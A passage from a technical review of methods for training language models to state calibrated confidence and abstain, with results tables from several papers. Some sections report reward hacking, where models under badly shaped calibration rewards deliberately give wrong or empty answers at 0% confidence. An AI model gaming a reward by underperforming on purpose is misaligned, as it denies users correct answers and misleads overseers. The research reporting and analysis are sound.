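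The hallucination rate is also not a form of expected calibration error (ECE), because its calculation doesn't use confidence. A model that guesses on every question has a hallucination rate of 100% but can still have an ECE of zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could also answer everything correctly while stating 0% confidence, which would give it no hallucinations and the worst possible calibration.

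A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is overconfident. The model might give an answer that it assigns only a 5% chance of being right, because a reward based only on correctness favors any guess over declining to answer.

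## Training stated confidence with scoring rules

Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing and does not correct the confidence a model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by also scoring the stated confidence. A model trained with the paper's method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), still guesses, but it should report how likely the guess is to be right.

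### One training step

The model receives a question and writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the answer key and gives it a mark of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

reward = mark − (q − mark)²

The model writes 32 responses to each question, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. With only four responses, the calculation might look like this:

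| Response | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confidence | .99 | +.745 |
| Right, 60% confidence | .84 | +.595 |
| Wrong, 20% confidence | −.04 | −.285 |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | −.81 | −1.055 |

Training makes the two right responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with the strongest effect on the wrong answer at 90%. Each result applies to the whole response, so the wrong answer at 20% also becomes less likely, even though its confidence was sensible. Its likelihood falls much less, however, and over many questions that difference teaches the model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, and Damani and colleagues leave that step out.

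### How right-or-wrong marks teach a probability

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest average score over many answers by stating its actual chance of being right, although no single score contains that probability. On questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, however, the advantage of doing so is small compared with the effect of chance. Stating 90% instead of 70% gains .08 on each right answer and loses .32 on each wrong one, for an average loss of .04. It takes about 80 answers for that loss to reach twice its standard error, which is roughly when it can be distinguished from chance. The model doesn't need to see the same question 80 times, because the same weights produce its confidence on every question, and what it learns from one affects its confidence on similar ones.

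The main training set has 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but Damani and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They didn't tell the model which questions had missing evidence, but it could still learn to lower its confidence on them because it answered them correctly less often.

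One question was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant paragraphs removed. The RLCR model noted that the remaining text mentioned French and Italian films, and answered "French" with 40% confidence. A model trained only for correctness answered "American". The answer key had "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader required an exact match, so even "French" would count as wrong. This training therefore teaches a model to state its probability of matching the answer key, which may differ from its probability of being right.

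### Why the reward also favors accuracy

A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, so a penalty for miscalibration might train a model to give wrong answers. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward doesn't favor this.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected mark is p whatever confidence the model states, so q affects only the squared error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the best choice is q = p. The average squared error is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

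p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, which is never more than p².

The proof extends to other scoring rules. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and wrong. As p increases, the expected reward for an honest answer changes at the rate

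λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The best q also shifts as p increases, but a tiny shift away from an optimum has no first-order effect on the reward. For squared error the bracket is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus makes the log score safe at every p.

The theorem describes the best behavior under the reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. RLCR also rewards improvement less than a correctness-only reward does on questions the model usually gets wrong, and more on questions it usually gets right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds .03 to the expected reward under RLCR, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds .17. Under a correctness-only reward, each adds .10.

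### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the modified HotpotQA questions, once with RLCR and once with a reward for correctness alone. They tested both versions on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| Test | Accuracy: correctness only | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: correctness only | ECE: RLCR |
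|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | .37 | .03 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | .38 | .06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | .88 | .34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | .09 | .30 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | .60 | .16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | .61 | .19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | .20 | .20 |

On the six unfamiliar sets, ECE averaged .21 with RLCR, .46 with the correctness-only reward and .40 for the base model. Average AUROC was .68 with RLCR and .50 with the correctness-only reward, which is chance. The correctness-only model stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence didn't help identify its mistakes. Damani and colleagues point out that its low ECE on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, because about 90% of its answers there were right.

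The RLCR model's confidence varied with the question, but not nearly enough. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If the calibration errors within each set all ran in one direction, confidence rose by about 15 points from SimpleQA to CommonsenseQA, while accuracy rose by 79. People in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest had a similar problem after calibration training.

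Part of the improvement might come from the instruction to analyze uncertainty rather than from the reward. Damani and colleagues separated the two effects by testing each model with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis of uncertainty | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | .37 | .46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | .34 | .39 |
| RLCR | No | .09 | .26 |
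| RLCR | Yes | .03 | .21 |

The instruction alone helped a little, but the reward alone helped a great deal. This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated outcomes can teach a model calibrated confidence that a prompt doesn't bring out, at least in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Training on 15,000 math problems had similar effects. RLCR reduced ECE from .26 to .10 on math and from .49 to .25 on unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy on those subjects was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-only reward. A variant that first learned from 500 example analyses by DeepSeek-R1 was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

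The size of the benefit depends on the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from .38 to .09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from .36 to .23 for Qwen3-8B.

### How a reward can pay for wrong answers

A model rewarded only for calibration can lose its accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy, and it soon began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0, but its accuracy also fell to 0. They prevented the collapse by applying the reward only to the analysis and confidence, an approach they credit to an earlier method called Rewarding Doubt. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and ECE was .08, although AUROC was only .53.

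Including a bonus for correctness doesn't help if it is too small. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study what happens when the squared-error penalty is twice as large as in RLCR. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

| Chance of being right | Honest answer, single penalty | Honest answer, doubled penalty | Deliberate mistake at 0% confidence |
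|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | .01 | −.08 | 0 |
| 30% | .09 | −.12 | 0 |
| 50% | .25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | .49 | .28 | 0 |
| 90% | .81 | .72 | 0 |

With the doubled penalty, a model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. A log score with a bonus of 1 is worse, because the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

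They tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, using their own version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Single penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which suggests that the model was failing questions selectively. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy was between 39% and 53% with the correctness-only reward and below 0.1% with the doubled penalty.

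Yet the doubled penalty had almost no effect on ordinary HotpotQA questions or on another math set, BigMath, even though the model got only about a third of the hard BigMath problems right. Damani and colleagues had also found that the log score ruined accuracy in a simple guessing game but not on HotpotQA. One possible reason that an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always lower accuracy is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces, and a model that never answers "Unknown" at 0% confidence can't be rewarded for doing so. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

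A simple test shows whether a reward is safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is proper, and higher confidence never lowers f or raises g. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected reward for reporting p honestly grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This rate never decreases as p increases, so if it isn't negative near p = 0, it is never negative. The test is therefore whether a right answer at almost 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails.

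Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting these conditions is equivalent to a weighted combination of rewards with stated abstention thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Many different rewards have their highest expected value at the true probability, but they differ in how much a model loses by stating a different one. Squared error penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Other rewards treat the two errors differently. For example, Tan and colleagues' Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily.

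The table gives the expected penalty for stating 90% or 50% when the true probability is 70%, and the gain from raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20%. The last column shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems.

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Gain from 10% to 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | .100 | 53% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | .004 | .006 | .084 | 53% |
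| Overconfidence-4 | .018 | .024 | .046 | 53% |
| Squared error, as in RLCR | .040 | .040 | .030 | 51% |
| Underconfidence-4 | .081 | .049 | .021 | 49% |
| Brier-log hybrid | .130 | .047 | .016 | 33% |

In the experiments, rewards lower on this list produced less overconfident models. The trend held for three small models and several sets of questions, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. All of these rewards favor the true probability, but training stops short of the optimum, so the shape of the reward affects whether the model's stated confidence ends up above or below the true probability.

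Rewards further down the same list increase less when a model improves on hard questions, which may explain the lower accuracy on DeepMath. This explanation is tentative because accuracy on the other sets was nearly the same for all of these rewards. A developer who expects a model to end up overconfident could still choose a reward further down the list to offset the overconfidence.

### Supervised training

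A model can also learn to state confidence without reinforcement learning. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to predict a confidence for each question and answer. Each training label was the model's average accuracy on similar questions, so it was already a probability. *ConfTuner* criticizes this approach for assuming that the questions in a group are equivalent. Suppose half the sums in a group are easy and the model always gets them right, but it gets only 40% of the hard ones right. Every label would be 70%, which is 30 points too low for the easy sums and 30 points too high for the hard ones.

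*ConfTuner* instead trains on right-or-wrong marks, using a loss called the tokenized Brier score. After writing an answer, and just before stating its confidence, the model has a probability tᵢ of writing each whole number i from 0 to 100. If y is the mark, the loss is

Σ tᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × .81 + 0.4 × .25 = .586. If it is right, the loss is 0.6 × .01 + 0.4 × .25 = .106. Averaged over many answers with a probability p of being right, the loss is

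Σ tᵢ (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

RLCR gives feedback only on the confidence figures the model states, whereas this loss scores all 101 possible figures after every answer. The loss also can't reward a deliberate mistake, because the answer is already fixed when it applies. However, it doesn't train the model to answer better.

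The method was tested on three post-trained models, using HotpotQA for training and GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA as the unfamiliar sets.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE: before | HotpotQA ECE: after | Unfamiliar sets ECE: before | Unfamiliar sets ECE: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .48 | .04 | .23 | .13 |
| Ministral 8B | .68 | .10 | .38 | .21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .63 | .42 | .31 | .25 |

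Calibration improved much less for Qwen than for the other two, even on the kind of question it was trained on.

### Separating confidence from reasoning

RLCR applies one reward to a whole response, including the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, then making right answers more likely also raises the model's average confidence, but an overconfident model needs its average confidence to fall.

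This doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best final behavior, not the path toward it. The argument is also weaker than it appears, because its derivation of how to improve calibration holds the model's accuracy fixed, though higher accuracy would itself close part of the gap.

Ma and colleagues' solution is to reward correctness and calibration separately. The correctness reward changes only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward changes only the stated confidence. The calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among the model's eight attempts at the question. If five of the eight are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one. The target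 therefore includes an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, which varies less than a single mark.

Tan and colleagues object that this reward is not a proper score. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones would earn the most by always stating 81%, although only 62.5% of its attempts are correct. Using only the group's share of correct attempts as the target would avoid this, but it did worse in practice. The table shows averages over five math tests for Qwen3-8B.

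| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | .372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | .139 |
| Separate rewards, combined target | 60.8% | .128 |
| Separate rewards, group share only | 60.5% | .209 |
| Separate rewards, single marks only | 58.7% | .138 |
| Combined target without separation | 57.3% | .258 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize RLCR's lower accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, where it got 32.8% right and their method got 41.6%. That set has only 30 problems, however, and across all five tests RLCR was less than a percentage point below the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. Asking for a number may therefore cause much of the accuracy loss that appears to come from calibration, and separation seems to avoid that loss.

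Separation worked less well for Damani and colleagues, whose confidence-only training produced an AUROC of .53. They began it after accuracy training had finished, whereas Ma and colleagues trained both parts together. The timing may matter because a model's confidence has to keep up with its changing accuracy.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a mark for the answer alone doesn't discourage high confidence in such cases. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore ask the model for two figures, its confidence in its reasoning (r) and its confidence in its answer (a). They start with the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

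- If the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to (a − r)², so the two figures should agree.
- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to r², so confidence in the reasoning should have been low.

Nobody marks the reasoning itself. Lee and Lee trained two Qwen models on math problems and tested them on six unfamiliar sets.

| Model | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
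|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 47.3% | .20 | .16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 51.6% | .22 | .17 |

AUROC rose from .66 to .69 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at .54 for Qwen2.5-7B. So for Qwen2.5-7B, the extra penalty mostly adjusted the level of confidence and didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The full reward is no longer exactly proper. With both penalties weighted at 0.1, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 68.6% confidence. This slight pull toward underconfidence could help models that are overconfident on new subjects, but it can't explain the whole improvement. The penalty for wrong answers reduced ECE to .15 when used alone, even though in theory it shouldn't affect confidence in the answer, because a model could avoid it by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning. The two confidence figures are most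 likely linked inside the model, so training it to state less confidence in its reasoning also lowers its confidence in the answer.

### Scoring several answers at once

All of these methods score one answer, so they don't directly train the model's confidence in the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, a separate format reward requires the confidences to add up to at most 100%.

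On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, training a model to list alternatives raised the average number of correct diagnoses among three from 0.65 with ordinary RLCR to 0.77. The effect on the model's first answer depended on the task. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 43% on the medical cases but rose from 27% to 48% on programming tasks.

### Training toward the model's own uncertainty

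Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aim to make a model's stated confidence match its own uncertainty, which they estimate from how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. They call this faithful calibration. It differs from ordinary calibration because a model that gives the same false date in every sample should state confidence close to 100%.

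Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), asks the model for a confidence after each sentence of its response. It then takes these steps:

1. Estimate the model's actual confidence in each sentence from the consistency of its samples.
2. Calculate F, the share of sentences where the stated and estimated confidence are close.
3. Ask the model to predict F.
4. Calculate Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)².
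5. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, multiply that part of its training signal by 1 + Z.

If three of four sentences match, F is .75. A prediction of .50 then gives a Z of .94 and a multiplier of 1.94, while a prediction of 0 gives a multiplier of 1.44. Among faithful responses, training therefore favors those whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

The reward has further terms for correctness and for calibration against actual outcomes. Without them, a model could earn a high reward for being consistently wrong and certain of it. Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report that the extra multiplier preserved accuracy and, in the best case, improved results by 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

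A second stage uses another language model to turn the numbers into phrases suited to the reader, so developers can change the wording without repeating the training.

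## Stating a threshold, an instruction or a principle

Training with a scoring rule takes thousands of graded answers. Telling a model in words how sure it should be before it answers takes almost no effort, and the user can choose a different level of caution for each question. But this works only if the model follows the instruction and has a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

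### The penalty that matches a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than t, so t is the abstention threshold. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is .75/.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of .8 − .2 × 3 = .2, and one with a 70% chance has .7 − .3 × 3 = −.2. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 points gives 90%.

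Kalai and colleagues point out that giving credit for declining to answer creates the same incentive. If declining earns 75% of the marks for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They call a question an open rubric if the test-taker is told how errors and abstentions are scored.

The formula also applies to a whole test. If a model answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its average score is k(a − t)/(1 − t). A negative score therefore means that the model's answers were right less often than the threshold t requires.

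### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rule added to each of the 4,326 questions. The table shows scores at a penalty of 1. The last column adds the earlier check for consistency between two answers.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .43 | .46 | .55 |
| GPT-5 | .05 | .18 | .30 |
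| Grok 4 | .02 | .22 | .26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .07 | .14 | .17 |

Stating the rule raised every score, and in all cases but one, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. But without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% confident, the models got fewer than 75% of their answers right, and at the 90% threshold they got fewer than 90% right.

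A model can get this result while following the rule exactly. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of being right on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. At a penalty of 3, its estimate implies an average score of .9 − .1 × 3 = .6 points per answer, so it answers, but its actual average is .6 − .4 × 3 = −.6. Stating the rule more clearly wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the estimate. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. However, a model that mostly ignored the threshold could get the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which problem a model has.

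Instructions can change how willing a model is to answer. GPT-5-mini normally declines most SimpleQA questions. When it was instructed to always make a best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but it also got 76.7% of the questions wrong. Stated rules therefore make it possible to rank models by accuracy without penalizing those that are normally cautious.

### Whether models apply the threshold

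Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, separated the two possible problems by asking models for a confidence as well as a decision. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is the better choice only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, and neither their decisions nor their stated confidence changed much with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

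The researchers then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are relative to the size of the penalty, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score: model decides | Score: rule applied to stated confidence |
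|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −.688 | −.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −.537 | −.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −.517 | −.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −.775 | −.462 |

The difference between the two scores is how much the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence. The remaining loss, in the last column, comes from overconfidence. GPT-5-nano's loss came almost entirely from not acting on its stated confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a good deal from both problems.

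*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same with 11 models on grade-school math, medical exam questions and GPQA. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even at a penalty of 100, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. These results seem to conflict with the SimpleQA experiment, where models did respond to the threshold, but the type of question may explain the difference. Perhaps models can recognize a name they know nothing about more easily than they can foresee a mistake in their own reasoning.

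The wording of the instruction also affects how often a model declines to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the prompt they had used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. They wrote 20 paraphrases with the help of another model, and 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase in their main experiment, so the Gemma results there come from a prompt chosen because it produced abstention.

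Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of wording and the effect of the threshold separately. The main test used 12 versions of four small open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. All but one of these wordings set the threshold at 75%:

| Wording | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same, with a request to be brief | 9% |
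| The rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' wording, with replies limited to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

With the wording in the last row, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the added line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points. A higher threshold should raise the rate, so the last row alone doesn't show that the models were obeying a strict threshold. The models already declined 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. But this only partly explains the result, because the abstention rates of four other models started much lower and also rose by at most 3.4 points.

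The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. With the original wording, they reversed themselves on an average of 13.5% of questions in ways that no fixed estimate of the chance of being right could justify, such as declining at one threshold and then answering at a higher one.

Moon also tried giving the models the confidence estimate they needed. Each model saw its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was right, and a threshold, and had to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged .04, and .18 when the prompt contained only the numbers. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored .46 with the question included, but on ordinary questions its abstention rate still barely changed with the threshold. So a model may be partly able to compare two numbers it is given without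 making the same comparison when it decides whether to answer.

### Training with a stated threshold

Training can teach a model to apply one particular confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

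Partway through training, the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles. It later declined only 10% of them, but still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. It seems to have learned to be cautious in general before it learned which puzzles it could safely answer.

The method also worked on harder math. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model declined 34% of the problems. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, this change raises the average score from about −0.25 to 0.35.

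This puts the threshold into the model's weights, so a user who wants a different one needs a different model. Several groups have tried, with less success, to train a single model that follows whatever threshold the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on a random mixture of stated penalties. It declined to answer only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for one penalty each.

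Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each example. They stated the threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The threshold hardly affected how often the model declined to answer, and the model declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where guessing is never worse than declining. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

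In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but its training set had only 504 questions. They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. Compared with a threshold on the original model's corrected P(True), the selector increased the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, though, the selector still scored worse than declining every question.

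Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of the right decision at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which was not in the training data, the model answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. After Moon added examples at 30% and 70%, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with rates of 64%, 27% and 5% at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%. But both versions were fragile. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions answered at 75% rose from 1% to more than 90% for the first version, and to 93% for the second.

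### How threshold rewards add up to a scoring rule

Wu and colleagues got better results by taking the threshold out of the prompt. Their model gives a confidence with every answer, and a program withholds the answer if that confidence is below the user's threshold. The program always makes this comparison correctly, so training only has to make the confidence accurate.

The reward for this comes directly from the threshold rule. A stated confidence of 70% amounts to a decision at every threshold, which is to answer at those below 70% and decline at those above. So we can score it at every threshold and take an average. Let the weight on threshold t be 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 over the whole range and counts high thresholds less because their penalties are so large. At thresholds above c the model declines and scores 0, so only those from 0 to c matter. For a right answer, the average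 is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × 1 dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

For a wrong answer, the factor of 1 − t cancels, and the average is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × (−t/(1 − t)) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are the rewards in RLCR, which subtracts a squared error from the mark for correctness. An answer at 70% confidence receives .91 if it is right and −.49 if it is wrong. Raising the confidence on a wrong answer from 60% to 80% lowers the reward by .28, which is the total weighted penalty for answering at the thresholds in between. Wu and colleagues reach the same formula by rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1 and then weighting all thresholds equally.

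Weighting the thresholds differently produces a different scoring rule. Proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, a general result that Moon credits to Schervish (1989). Wu and colleagues also tried weights concentrated near 0 and 1, which produce a rule resembling the log score. A developer who chooses a scoring rule therefore also chooses how much each threshold matters, perhaps without realizing it.

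Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math with the squared-error version. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and on SimpleQA, which is unlike the training data. They also asked larger models to state their confidence without this training.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 29.1% | .63 | .72 | 6.2% | .82 | .56 |
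| Qwen3-4B, after | 39.5% | .18 | .90 | 5.8% | .46 | .70 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | .16 | .71 | 43.8% | .10 | .84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | .43 | .70 | 54.5% | .45 | .56 |

On math, the small model became about as well calibrated as GPT-5 and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone left the model's SmoothECE at .56, so the improvement came from the new reward.

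Gemini 2.5 Pro is poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, so when Wu and colleagues say that the trained model rivals it there, that is weak evidence of good calibration. Gemini got 54.5% of questions right, and its calibration error of .45 is close to the worst that overconfidence could produce at that accuracy. A model that got 6% right while stating 52% confidence on every question would have about the same error.

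Applying the threshold outside the model can also reduce performance. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their fixed-penalty models with an RLCR-style model whose stated confidence they checked against a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty. When errors were penalized, the fixed-penalty models scored higher, especially at high penalties. One possible reason is that a model trained for a single penalty only has to learn one boundary, whereas a stated confidence has to be accurate at every level.

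### Asking for confidence

An instruction can also ask the model how sure it is. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues published one of the main early comparisons of ways to ask. According to Terven and colleagues' summary, stated confidence was often too high, and the benefits of the different ways of asking were uneven. A prompt may also improve calibration without improving discrimination, or the reverse.

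Newer results suggest that a model's training strongly affects the confidence it states. Wu and colleagues asked every model to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 on the last line of its response. On BeyondAIME, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max all solved between 52% and 55% of the problems, but their calibration errors (SmoothECE) were .16, .43 and .45, respectively. Since the prompt was the same and accuracy was similar, the differences must come from the models.

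Letting a model reason first may improve its calibration. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error (SmoothECE) was .32 without extended reasoning and .20 with it, while its accuracy rose by only about a point. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning, but the chat models they tested predated training that rewards long reasoning.

Instructions about admitting ignorance can easily make a model abstain too often. Moon describes an experiment by Zong and colleagues (2026) in which an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. In the same work, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, although the two can create identical incentives. A model that calculated expected scores would treat them alike, so these models were probably responding to the mention of abstention itself.

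### Written principles

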